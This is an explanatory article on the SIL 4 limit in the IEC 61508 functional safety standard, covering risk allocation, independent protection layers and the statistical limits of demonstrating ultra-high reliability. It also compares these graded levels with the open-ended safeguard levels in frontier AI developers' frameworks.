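# The SIL 4 limit in functional safety and the undefined upper safety levels of frontier AI frameworks

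## Hazards, safety functions and graded safety levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with automatic protection, such as the sensors, controllers, valves and switches that act when a machine or plant becomes dangerous. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Engineers use it to grade each protective function by how dependable it must be, on a scale of four safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the highest.

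Since 2023, developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models have drawn up their own graded schemes, which commit them to stronger safeguards as a model's abilities become more dangerous. They have often left the highest levels unspecified, so the engineers' scale, which has a fixed top level, is a natural comparison.

### A vessel under pressure

In a plant where a steel vessel holds flammable gas, an ordinary control system keeps the pressure in its normal range by adjusting a feed valve. If that system fails, the pressure may climb until the vessel bursts. So the plant has a separate automatic shutdown, with its own pressure sensor, which closes the gas supply when the reading passes a limit.

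The terms for describing this arrangement come from Part 4 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second and current edition of the standard. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which here is the gas under pressure, and it is present whether or not anything goes wrong. If the vessel bursts, that is a hazardous event, and whether it harms anyone depends on who is nearby and whether they can get away.

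Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context. IEC ties it to the current values of society, so somebody has to choose it rather than calculate it from facts about the vessel. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples of such choices from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶.

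Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Designers try to reduce it to the tolerable level and do not expect to reach zero. The IEC defines safety only as "freedom from unacceptable risk".

A safety function is an action that brings a hazardous process to a safe state or keeps it there. For the vessel, it might be to close the supply valve within two seconds when the pressure passes 12 bar. An introductory guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) gives a similar example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The guide separately specifies how certain the function must be to work, which in this example is SIL 2. The certainty needed increases with the severity of the injury (a bruise or an amputated hand) and with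 how often people lift the cover.

Not every protection is a safety function in this sense. A thermal sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor is functional safety because it detects the overheating and responds. Better insulation on the same motor guards against the same hazard without responding to anything, so IEC classes it as another kind of safety. The pressure vessel may also have a mechanical relief valve and a bund (a wall to contain spills). IEC's 1997 draft of the definitions counts both towards the total reduction in risk, although neither is electronic. The 2004 guide puts removing or reducing the hazard through design ahead of any protection added around it.

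### What IEC 61508 covers

The standard was developed largely because computers came into use in safety systems. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recounts that before the 1980s engineers built shutdown logic from electromechanical relays, which they found fairly easy to understand and verify. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Software was harder to check and easier to alter, and a fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. The 1998 edition came out of an effort to find ways to use the new technology safely despite these problems.

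IEC 61508 applies to safety-related systems that contain electrical, electronic or programmable electronic parts, in any industry, from the first concept to decommissioning. IEC's examples include emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, railway signalling, crane load indicators, dose control on radiotherapy machines and fly-by-wire flight controls. A system includes everything from the sensor to the final valve or brake, along with any critical action by a human operator. Committees for particular industries have since written their own versions of the standard, such as IEC 61511 for process plants.

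The standard does not cover hazards from the protective equipment itself, such as electric shock. Analysts must consider malicious acts when they list hazards, but other standards cover the precautions against sabotage. Part 1 of the 2010 edition does not set the SIL for any function. The design team must derive it from a risk analysis, for which the standard supplies only a framework and some example methods. In one method, the team uses a chart to rate how bad the consequences would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid the harm, and how likely the event is. The automation engineer John O’Sullivan reproduces a version in which the ratings lead to a SIL, a finding that no special measures are needed, or a finding that the case is too severe for a single system.

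### The four levels

The measure used for the scale depends on how often the function has to act. Low-demand functions, like the shutdown on the vessel, act less than about once a year. They are measured by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the function fails when it has to act. The risk reduction factor, which is one divided by the PFD, is how many times rarer the function makes the accident. High-demand functions act more often, and continuous ones act all the time as part of normal operation. Both are measured by the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

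| Level | Low demand: PFD | Low demand: risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each step up the table requires failures to be ten times rarer. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC project record (2026). IEC's 2025 draft of that edition keeps the outer limits of 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour.

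To see how a team reads the table, suppose that the vessel's control system lets the pressure run away once every ten years, and that every runaway would burst the vessel if nothing intervened. Suppose too that the tolerable frequency of a burst is once in 2,000 years. The shutdown then has to make bursts 200 times rarer than runaways:

burst frequency = runaway frequency × PFD = 0.1 per year × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year

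A risk reduction factor of 200 corresponds to a PFD of 0.005, which falls in the SIL 2 band. Lundteigen uses the same figure and explains that such a function may fail no more than once in 200 demands.

The separate column for hourly rates exists because an idle function can be broken without anybody knowing. The shutdown valve might stick in March, and nobody would find out until the next test or the next runaway. If hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate λ per hour and technicians test the valve every T hours, a simple single-channel function is out of action for about λT/2 of the time on average, and that fraction is its PFD. With λ at one in a million per hour and a yearly test (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044, within SIL 2. Fly-by-wire controls run continuously, so a dangerous failure creates danger at once, and the useful measure is how often such failures happen. A rate of 10⁻⁹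 per hour, the lower limit for SIL 4, means one failure in about 114,000 years of operation.

The table deliberately omits risk reduction factors for continuous use. Some published tables include them, such as O'Sullivan's, where the figures run up to a billion. But these figures are the reciprocals of the hourly failure rates. They give the average number of hours between dangerous failures, whereas a risk reduction factor compares the accident rate with and without protection.

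Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, which reproduces guidance from IEC, explains that a SIL belongs to a safety function rather than to a plant or a component. A "SIL 3" component is one that can support safety functions up to that level. Buying what suppliers call a "SIL 3 controller" does not achieve SIL 3, because the function also depends on the sensor, the valve and the wiring.

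The level is not a property of the hazard either. If the vessel also has an independent relief valve, and the team credits that valve with making bursts ten times rarer, the electronic shutdown only needs to reduce their frequency by a factor of 20 and drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though the gas and pressure are unchanged. One system may also carry several functions at different levels. IEC then applies the requirements of the highest level to the whole system, unless the functions are sufficiently independent.

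### What the numbers leave out

By the formula above, testing the shutdown valve monthly instead of yearly would cut its PFD to about 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 range. The change would not make the shutdown a SIL 3 function, because a PFD covers only some of the ways a function can fail.

IEC's 1997 draft separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. Parts wear out at unpredictable moments but at fairly predictable rates, so engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the equipment's design, software, specification or operation, and it recurs until somebody changes that cause. Engineers can't calculate its likelihood from a wear rate. If a programmer enters the vessel's pressure limit in the wrong unit, for example, the valve will pass every monthly test, but the shutdown will fail whenever there is a runaway.

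In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It instead sets required practices for each level, stricter as the level rises, and lets a designer claim the level's target figure for a function once all the requirements are met. This convention is based on industrial experience and judgement, and nobody has measured the whole of the claimed figure.

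According to Lundteigen, SILs are used alongside failure probabilities because a probability gives an engineer little help in deciding how to write the software or what procedures and tools to use, whereas the SIL determines how much effort each of these needs. The SIL also restricts the choice of hardware. In the tables that O'Sullivan reproduces, a device with too little field experience, 90 to 99 per cent of whose failures are either harmless or caught by its own diagnostics, can support no more than SIL 2 on its own. It can support SIL 3 only in an arrangement that survives one fault, and SIL 4 only in one that survives two. Duplicated hardware is still vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw defeats several channels at once. For example, the wrongly entered pressure limit would defeat both halves of a duplicated shutdown if an engineer copied it into each.

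### Capability thresholds and safeguard standards

AI can have two roles here. It can be part of the protection, for instance as software that helps decide when to shut a process down. IEC's 2025 draft has new wording on which classes of such software the standard covers. In AI developers' frameworks, the model is instead the potential source of harm, like the gas in the vessel.

These frameworks concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of their time. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. Newer models have long since overtaken all three, so the term now refers to those newer models.

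A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. For example, one threshold in the October 2024 version of the AI company Anthropic's framework concerned the ability to help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

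The threshold refers to what the model can do, not to how likely a catastrophe is. Koessler and colleagues regard the likelihood and severity of harm as the better basis in principle. A company could decide, for example, whether to accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. But they consider such estimates highly unreliable, while abilities are easier to test. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out the level of ability at which a model would exceed it, and use that level as the practical trigger. The first step resembles choosing a tolerable risk for the vessel.

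A safeguard standard is the set of protections that a developer requires once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic calls its graded sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the 2024 policy, ASL-2 applied to the models of that time, and crossing the weapons threshold required ASL-3. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 was sufficient. It also allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. The framework is voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) replaced that version with a third in February 2026.

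Like the SIL table, Anthropic's scale consists of numbered levels, and a greater danger calls for a higher level with more demanding requirements. Unlike the SIL table, it has no designated last level. The *safety integrity level* entry in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, defines a SIL as one level "out of a possible four", with level 4 the highest. If the tolerable frequency of a burst were once in two million years, the vessel's shutdown would need a risk reduction factor of 200,000, for which the SIL table has no row.

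## The SIL 4 limit and what it requires of designers

The table deliberately has no row for SIL 5. Engineers often shorten the rule to "there is no SIL 5", which combines three claims. First, a designer may not credit any single electronic system with more risk reduction than the top of SIL 4. Second, the plant as a whole can achieve far more risk reduction than that, provided that its other protections work independently of the electronic system. Third, even an analysis that calls only for SIL 4 is a reason to re-examine the design. The first two claims date from the first edition of IEC 61508. The second edition, in 2010, added the requirement to re-examine the design.

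### The ceiling for a single system

The introduction to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 limits how low a failure figure anyone can claim for a safety function carried out by a single safety-related system. The limit is the strictest value in the SIL 4 range, a PFD of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. A low-demand system can therefore be credited with a risk reduction factor of at most 100,000, and this maximum is the integrity ceiling.

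The binding clause concerns allocation, the stage at which a team divides the needed risk reduction among the available protections. In the final draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) ruled that no single system "shall be allocated" a target below the bottom of the SIL 4 band. The clause applies before anything is built, so a team can't set a target PFD of 10⁻⁶ for a single system and leave a supplier to find good enough equipment.

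Adding channels doesn't avoid the limit either. IEC notes that a single system can have more than one channel. A shutdown with three pressure sensors, two controllers and two valves in series is still one system, even if it keeps working when some of its parts fail. This redundancy can help a design reach SIL 4, but it can't justify a claim beyond that level.

IEC explains the limit in another note. The figures represent what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can achieve "at the present time", and simpler systems might do better. The 1997 draft has an almost identical note, so IEC's stated assessment has barely changed in nearly thirty years. The limit is a committee's judgement about technology, and a later edition could change it. Testing can't easily show whether the judgement is right, since failures this rare hardly ever occur in a trial.

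The note and the clause fit together slightly oddly. A very simple arrangement, such as a pressure switch wired directly to a valve, might fail less than once in 100,000 demands, but its designer still can't claim a figure that low because the clause makes no exception for simple systems.

### The ceiling on the risk graph

A team without reliable accident frequencies can't calculate a PFD target, so it uses a chart on which the SIL 4 limit appears as an outcome. The 1997 draft of Part 5, IEC's collection of example methods, contains two such charts.

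One is the risk graph, the rating chart that O'Sullivan also reproduces. The ratings for consequences, exposure and escape determine which of six rows applies, and the probability of the event determines which of three columns. Eleven of the eighteen cells contain a SIL, and six call for no safety measures or no special ones. The remaining cell, in the worst row and the most probable column, means "A single E/E/PES is not sufficient" (an E/E/PES is an electrical, electronic or programmable electronic system).

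In a machinery-sector version of the risk graph, the highest consequence class is "Very many people killed", and a team that selects it does not rate exposure or escape. If the event is relatively likely, an electronic system is not sufficient. If the probability is slight, the result is SIL 4, and if it is very slight, SIL 3. When there is little or no experience with the equipment, the team may calculate the probability, but IEC then requires a worst-case prediction. New technology therefore tends to get a higher rating than familiar technology with the same true risk.

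The other chart is the hazardous event severity matrix, on which the team also counts the independent protections. Each protection is assumed to make the accident ten times rarer. The worst case on the matrix is an extensive accident that is highly likely and that only the electronic system protects against. The matrix does not include SIL 4. Its entry for this case is SIL 3, with a footnote that one SIL 3 system does not reduce the risk enough and that the plant needs additional measures.

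IEC offers both charts as illustrations, and each industry has to calibrate its own. The last cell of a chart therefore need not correspond to a PFD of 10⁻⁵, and on the matrix it plainly corresponds to something less demanding. On both charts, a result in that cell means that designers must find more risk reduction outside the system.

### Risk reduction beyond the ceiling

The IEC allocation rules let a team draw on electronic systems, on safety systems that use other technology, such as mechanical relief valves, and on external facilities such as bunds. The more risk reduction a function needs, the more likely the team is to spread it over several systems. If the total falls short, the team has to change the arrangement and repeat the allocation. The draft also has a note that two or more electronic systems, if independent enough, may together achieve better figures than those in the SIL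 table.

If one protection fails on one demand in 100, another fails on one in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply and both fail on one demand in 100,000. A few moderately reliable layers can therefore easily surpass the SIL 4 limit on paper, but the calculation holds only if the failures really are independent.

For this reason IEC sets five conditions before a team may treat protections as independent:

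- They use totally different approaches to get the same result.
- They use different types of equipment.
- They share no parts, services or support systems, such as a power supply, whose failure could make all of them fail dangerously.
- They share no operating, maintenance or test procedures.
- They are far enough apart that a foreseeable failure does not affect more than one.

A spring-loaded relief valve on the pressure vessel meets most of these conditions. It vents gas, whereas the shutdown stops more gas from coming in. The spring opens the valve without any sensor, software or electricity. The condition about procedures is easier to break without noticing. If a technician sets both the relief valve and the shutdown using the same gauge that reads low, both will act too late.

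When a design breaks one of the conditions, the team can claim independence only if an analysis shows that a shared failure is sufficiently unlikely compared with the overall target. Even very diverse designs need precautions against rare events that could make everything fail at once. IEC gives aircraft crashes and earthquakes as examples.

Accident records support the emphasis on separate layers. Kenexis' *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2010), a guide by an engineering consultancy, lists recurring causes of major losses in the process industries, including poor testing, missing redundancy and people bypassing or defeating the safety system. A better PFD calculation would not have predicted that someone would switch the system off. The handbook recommends using several independent layers and keeping the shutdown's sensor, logic and valve separate from those of the ordinary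 control system.

### The duty to reconsider a SIL 4 design

The 1997 IEC draft allowed a design to rely on a single SIL 4 system if the designers provided either of two kinds of evidence. They could demonstrate explicitly, through both analysis and testing, that the system met its target. Or they could show extensive operating experience with the components, in a similar environment and in systems of comparable complexity, along with enough relevant data on hardware failures. The clause did not require designers to consider whether the plant needed SIL 4.

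Under clause 7.6.2.11 of Part 1 of the 2010 edition, a team whose allocation produces a SIL 4 function must reconsider the application to see whether changing any of the risk parameters would avoid the need for SIL 4. The team must consider adding non-electronic protections, reducing the severity of the consequences, and reducing their likelihood. If it still decides on SIL 4, it must carry out a further risk assessment using a quantitative method. That assessment must account for common-cause failures between the SIL 4 system and the other safety-related systems, and between the SIL 4 system and anything whose failure would call it into action.

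This requires a team to reconsider the design, but if the review finds no reasonable alternative, the team may still build the SIL 4 function. According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4 altogether because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate such a function. Engineers assume that a PFD below 10⁻⁵ is unachievable, so they respond to a requirement for one by redesigning or by setting a new performance target.

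Kenexis observes that instrumented safeguards are the only ones in a process plant that can come in good, better and best versions, which engineers match to the risk reduction they need. This can lead designers to take the process and its mechanical protections as given and leave the remaining risk to the electronics. On this reading, a SIL 4 result often means that the rest of the design does too little to reduce risk.

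The review may not succeed. Under the allocation rules, the team must then modify the arrangement and try again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The option of giving up comes from the theory of tolerable risk. In an annex on keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), IEC describes a region in which a risk is so great that people must refuse it altogether. The accompanying diagram includes an exception for extraordinary circumstances. Between that region and the region of trivial risks, an operator may run the plant if it has reduced the risk as far as is practicable, given the benefits and the cost of reducing it further.

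The third edition is still in preparation, and the catalogue lists CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-5:2025* (2025), the European draft of its Part 5, as "Not Published". If the limits in the 2025 draft are kept, the new edition will not change the SIL 4 limit.

### A worked example

Suppose that the pressure vessel holds enough gas to kill many people in the surrounding area. A dangerous overpressure arises 0.1 times a year, and the tolerable frequency of a burst is 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in ten million years. For a plant with a single protection system, IEC gives the formula:

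required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ demand rate = 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

The shutdown would have to fail no more than once in a million demands, which is a tenth of the lowest failure rate the SIL 4 limit allows. The table compares this design with four alternatives. By convention, the last column assigns a PFD exactly on the boundary between two levels to the lower level.

| Design | Overpressures per year | Tolerable bursts per year | PFD of relief valve | PFD required of shutdown | Level |
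|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown alone | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | none | 10⁻⁶ | Beyond SIL 4 |
| Shutdown and relief valve | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Smaller inventory | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | none | 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Smaller inventory and relief valve | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | SIL 1 |
| More dependable control system | 0.009 | 10⁻⁷ | none | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |

The relief valve fails on one demand in 100, so it cuts the risk reduction required of the shutdown system by a factor of 100. The total risk reduction is still a factor of a million, which exceeds the SIL 4 figure, but nobody has claimed more than SIL 3 for any single system.

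That result depends heavily on the two devices being independent. Suppose that both sense the pressure through the same pipe connection, and that debris blocks it in one overpressure out of 10,000. Both then fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁴, far higher than the 10⁻⁶ from coincidental failures, and bursts happen about 10⁻⁵ times a year, a hundred times too often. To stay near the target, the team has to keep shared failures well below one in a million demands. It has avoided claiming 10⁻⁶ for one system, but the separation between the two must now meet a standard at least as strict. The team can easily remove the shared pipe connection once somebody has spotted it. Shared weaknesses that nobody has spotted are harder to deal with, which is presumably why the conditions for independence cover visible features of the design as well as a probability.

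Reducing the inventory, meaning the amount of gas in the vessel, raises the tolerable frequency of an accident by making the accident less severe. On IEC's example scale, an occasional accident is an intolerable risk if its consequences are catastrophic, but a tolerable one if they are marginal and further reduction would cost more than it was worth. In the example, a smaller stock of gas might threaten one worker instead of a neighbourhood, and the people who set the criteria might accept such an accident at 10⁻⁵ a year. The shutdown then needs a PFD of only 10⁻⁴, a hundred times less demanding. Even if every device on the vessel fails, there is less gas to escape. IEC calls it "of primary importance" to eliminate hazards at source, although that work is outside the standard's scope.

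The team still has to justify the new tolerable frequency by showing that the smaller stock makes the worst outcome less severe. If the plant keeps the rest of the gas in a second vessel next door, a burst could involve both, and the danger will have fallen by less than the team calculated.

Either remedy alone brings the requirement only to a PFD of 10⁻⁴, the strictest edge of SIL 3. A shutdown with an actual PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would be well within the SIL 3 band but would still let bursts happen five times too often. With both remedies, the shutdown is allowed to fail once in 100 demands. A team could then design it for a lower PFD than required, as a margin against mistakes in the other figures.

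A team can't solve the problem by asserting that overpressures are rare, as the last row of the table shows. IEC doesn't allow a designer to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system. That is about one in eleven years, which is close to the rate in the example. To claim a lower rate, the designer has to treat the control system as safety-related and meet the standard's requirements for it. At the best end of SIL 1, the control system would fail dangerously once in a million hours, or about 0.009 times a year. If control failures are the only cause of overpressure, the shutdown then needs a PFD of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is just inside SIL 4, so the duty to reconsider would apply at once.

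### Process plants, railways and cars

Industries that have adapted IEC 61508 differ in how they treat the top of the scale. IEC 61511, the version for process plants, discourages its use the most. The first edition (2003) had a separate clause on SIL 4, which described single functions at that level as rare in the industry and told designers to avoid them where reasonably practicable. IEC removed the clause in the second edition (2016) and shifted the emphasis to the total risk reduction credited to all instrumented safeguards, meaning those that use sensors and control logic.

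The dividing line is now a combined risk reduction factor of 10,000, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. A claim above it needs quantitative justification, as the safety engineer Angela Summers explains in Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates*, and the team has to check the safeguards for common-cause failures. The second edition of IEC 61511 also asks the team to look first for ways to avoid such a claim, by changing the process or adding non-instrumented protections. Ordinary control systems can count as at most two protection layers, with a total risk reduction factor of 100.

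The choice of second layer therefore matters for the vessel. With a mechanical relief valve, the shutdown needs a risk reduction factor of exactly 10,000, which is within the limit. A second electronic shutdown with the same PFD as the valve would give the same calculated overall risk reduction, but the instrumented systems would then provide a total factor of a million, so the extra requirements would apply. Under IEC 61508, a single SIL 4 function triggers these requirements, so a designer could in principle avoid them by dividing the work between two lower-rated electronic systems, but that would not be enough in a process plant.

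Railway engineers use SIL 4 routinely. Lundteigen explains that many signalling functions need it because few other systems share the risk reduction. If a signalling system lets two trains onto the same stretch of track, it has no backup equivalent to a relief valve. The European standard for electronic signalling systems, EN 50129, therefore treats SIL 4 as normal. It has no SIL 5 either, but it does have a rule for functions that need a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the 2003 edition, designers who can divide such a function into independent sub-functions share the target among them and give each its own SIL. If they can't divide it, they must apply at least the SIL 4 methods and add other technical or operational measures, such as a speed restriction, so that the combination meets the target.

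Road vehicles have their own functional safety standard, ISO 26262, which uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers determine the level from how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how well the driver or others could control it. Only the worst rating on all three gives ASIL D. The usual target for random hardware failures at that level is a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

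The automotive method has no outcome corresponding to the last cell of the risk graph. Its highest severity class covers life-threatening and fatal injuries, however many people die, so the worst possible ratings still lead to ASIL D. That is probably adequate for a braking fault in a family car, which puts few people at risk. ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, for example with an ASIL B requirement on each. This lets them meet ASIL D with parts built to less demanding requirements, whereas independent layers in a chemical plant can take the total risk reduction beyond SIL 4.

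## Why the scale stops: how much reliability can be shown

The SIL 4 limit is partly a limit on evidence, because a shutdown might fail only once in a million demands without anybody being able to prove it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini distinguish building a very dependable computer system from demonstrating that it is dependable. They argue that the strictest safety requirements exceed what can be demonstrated more often than they exceed what can be built. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliable" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and argue that no practical amount of testing can establish such a rate for software. For functions that run continuously, SIL 3 and SIL 4 both require failure rates below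 10⁻⁷ per hour.

There are good reasons for such requirements. Even at civil aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini. That figure covers a single system, and an aircraft may have many.

### What a failure-free test record shows

Suppose that technicians put the pressure vessel's shutdown through n simulated overpressures and it works every time. If its true PFD is p, it has a probability of 1 − p of passing each test, so the chance of an unbroken run is:

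(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

To rule out a PFD of p or worse at 99% confidence, the technicians need a run so long that a system this bad would produce it no more than one time in 100. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.01 gives:

n = ln(100) ÷ p ≈ 4.6 ÷ p

At 95% confidence the multiplier falls to 3, because ln(20) is about 3.0. The same reasoning applies to continuous functions, with hours of operation replacing demands. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, compares these rules of thumb with the SIL scale. The table below extends the comparison to the SIL 4 limit.

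| Figure to be shown | Place on the SIL scale | Failure-free record, 95% confidence | Failure-free record, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFD of 10⁻² | SIL 1/SIL 2 boundary | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| PFD of 10⁻³ | SIL 2/SIL 3 boundary | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| PFD of 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3/SIL 4 boundary | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| PFD of 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 limit, low demand | 300,000 demands | 460,000 demands |
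| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | SIL 4 limit, continuous | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

The last figure is about 525,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

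Protection that acts only on demand is much easier to test, because technicians can simulate the demands. At one runaway every ten years, the vessel would take 460,000 years to produce 46,000 real demands. At one simulated overpressure a minute, the technicians could finish 46,000 tests in 32 days and 460,000 in about 320 days. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure the reliability of a very slow system if they can test it very quickly, although few of the real-time systems they have in mind qualify. With ten test rigs, the technicians could complete the 4.6 million failure-free tests needed for a PFD of 10⁻⁶ within a year. The arithmetic therefore explains why testing can show only so much reliability, but not why the limit should be 10⁻⁵.

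A single failure during the tests raises the number of tests required from 4.6/p to about 6.6/p. The shutdown would then need 66,000 tests with only that one failure to show a PFD of 10⁻⁴, and the technicians would have to leave the fault in place.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask what an observer should believe about a system after it has run without failure. In their model, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without failure should give the system a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. To conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours, this observer has to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In their example, a tester who wants a median of a million hours but has time for only a thousand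 hours of testing must practically believe in the million hours beforehand, so the grounds for that belief have to come from something other than the tests.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that the tests are independent trials drawn from the same mix of demands the system will meet in service, that nobody changes the system, and that the testers notice every failure.

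Tests are independent only if each starts from the same state. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), makes this a condition of valid statistical testing. A shutdown system that resets after every demand can meet the condition, but an operating system that runs for months generally can't, because what it does next depends on everything that has happened since it started. Ladkin considers it close to infeasible to establish an operating system's reliability through statistical testing, although an annex of IEC 61508 recommends the method for that purpose.

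Ladkin also shows how small a departure from realistic demands can invalidate a record. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its safety function, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The supplier's operating records will usually contain no cases of this. If a new customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail there, however long its clean record elsewhere. In another of his cases, the developers of a program assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

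Developers find it hard to leave a system unchanged when testing reveals a fault. Statistical models can estimate how reliability grows as developers repair faults, but further testing brings smaller and smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system in which, between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Testers find frequently triggered faults early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, and testers can rule this out only by running the repaired system for a long time. On a strict view, they must restart the count of failure-free tests after every change.

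### Why a second channel does not escape the limit

If nobody can show that one system has a PFD of 10⁻⁶, an obvious response is to build two systems with a PFD of 10⁻³ each, which takes only 4,600 failure-free tests per system to show. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million demands.

Suppose instead that 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that defeat both at once. Then:

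joint PFD = 0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

This is about fifty times worse than the figure for independent channels. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so improving the separate parts of the two channels would barely reduce it. A third channel would not help either if the same causes defeated it. To reduce the joint PFD to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the designers would have to cut the shared portion of failures to one in a thousand.

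Physical separation reduces the shared portion for hardware that wears out, but two copies of a program contain the same faults. Designers can have different teams write separate versions, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this approach, in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven of every 10,000 inputs, and versions failed together so often that the experimenters rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

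Even teams that never communicate can produce versions that fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each version has a one in ten chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on an easy one. Each version then has a PFD of 10⁻³. But both fail on a hard demand with probability 0.01, so the joint PFD is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ expected if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that when one version fails on an input, it is a sign that the input is difficult and the other version is more likely to fail too.

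Testers could try to measure the shared failures directly, but these may also be too rare to observe in a practical test. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so joint failures would occur about once in 10¹⁰ hours if the versions failed independently. If joint failures really occur once in 10⁷ hours, a test lasting a hundred years would probably reveal none, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. It is therefore difficult to show how much a second version helps, but in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that it brings some gain over a single version.

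### Claim limits for nuclear plants and aircraft

The British nuclear regulator, ONR, has turned this reasoning into a rule. Its guide says inspectors should not accept a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below about 0.3 for a computer-based safety system unless the operator makes a robust case for it. Even with the fullest justification, an operator cannot claim a PFD below 10⁻⁴ for any single computer-based system. British guidelines already contained that figure in 1991. ONR accepts that advances in software engineering may one day support a lower one.

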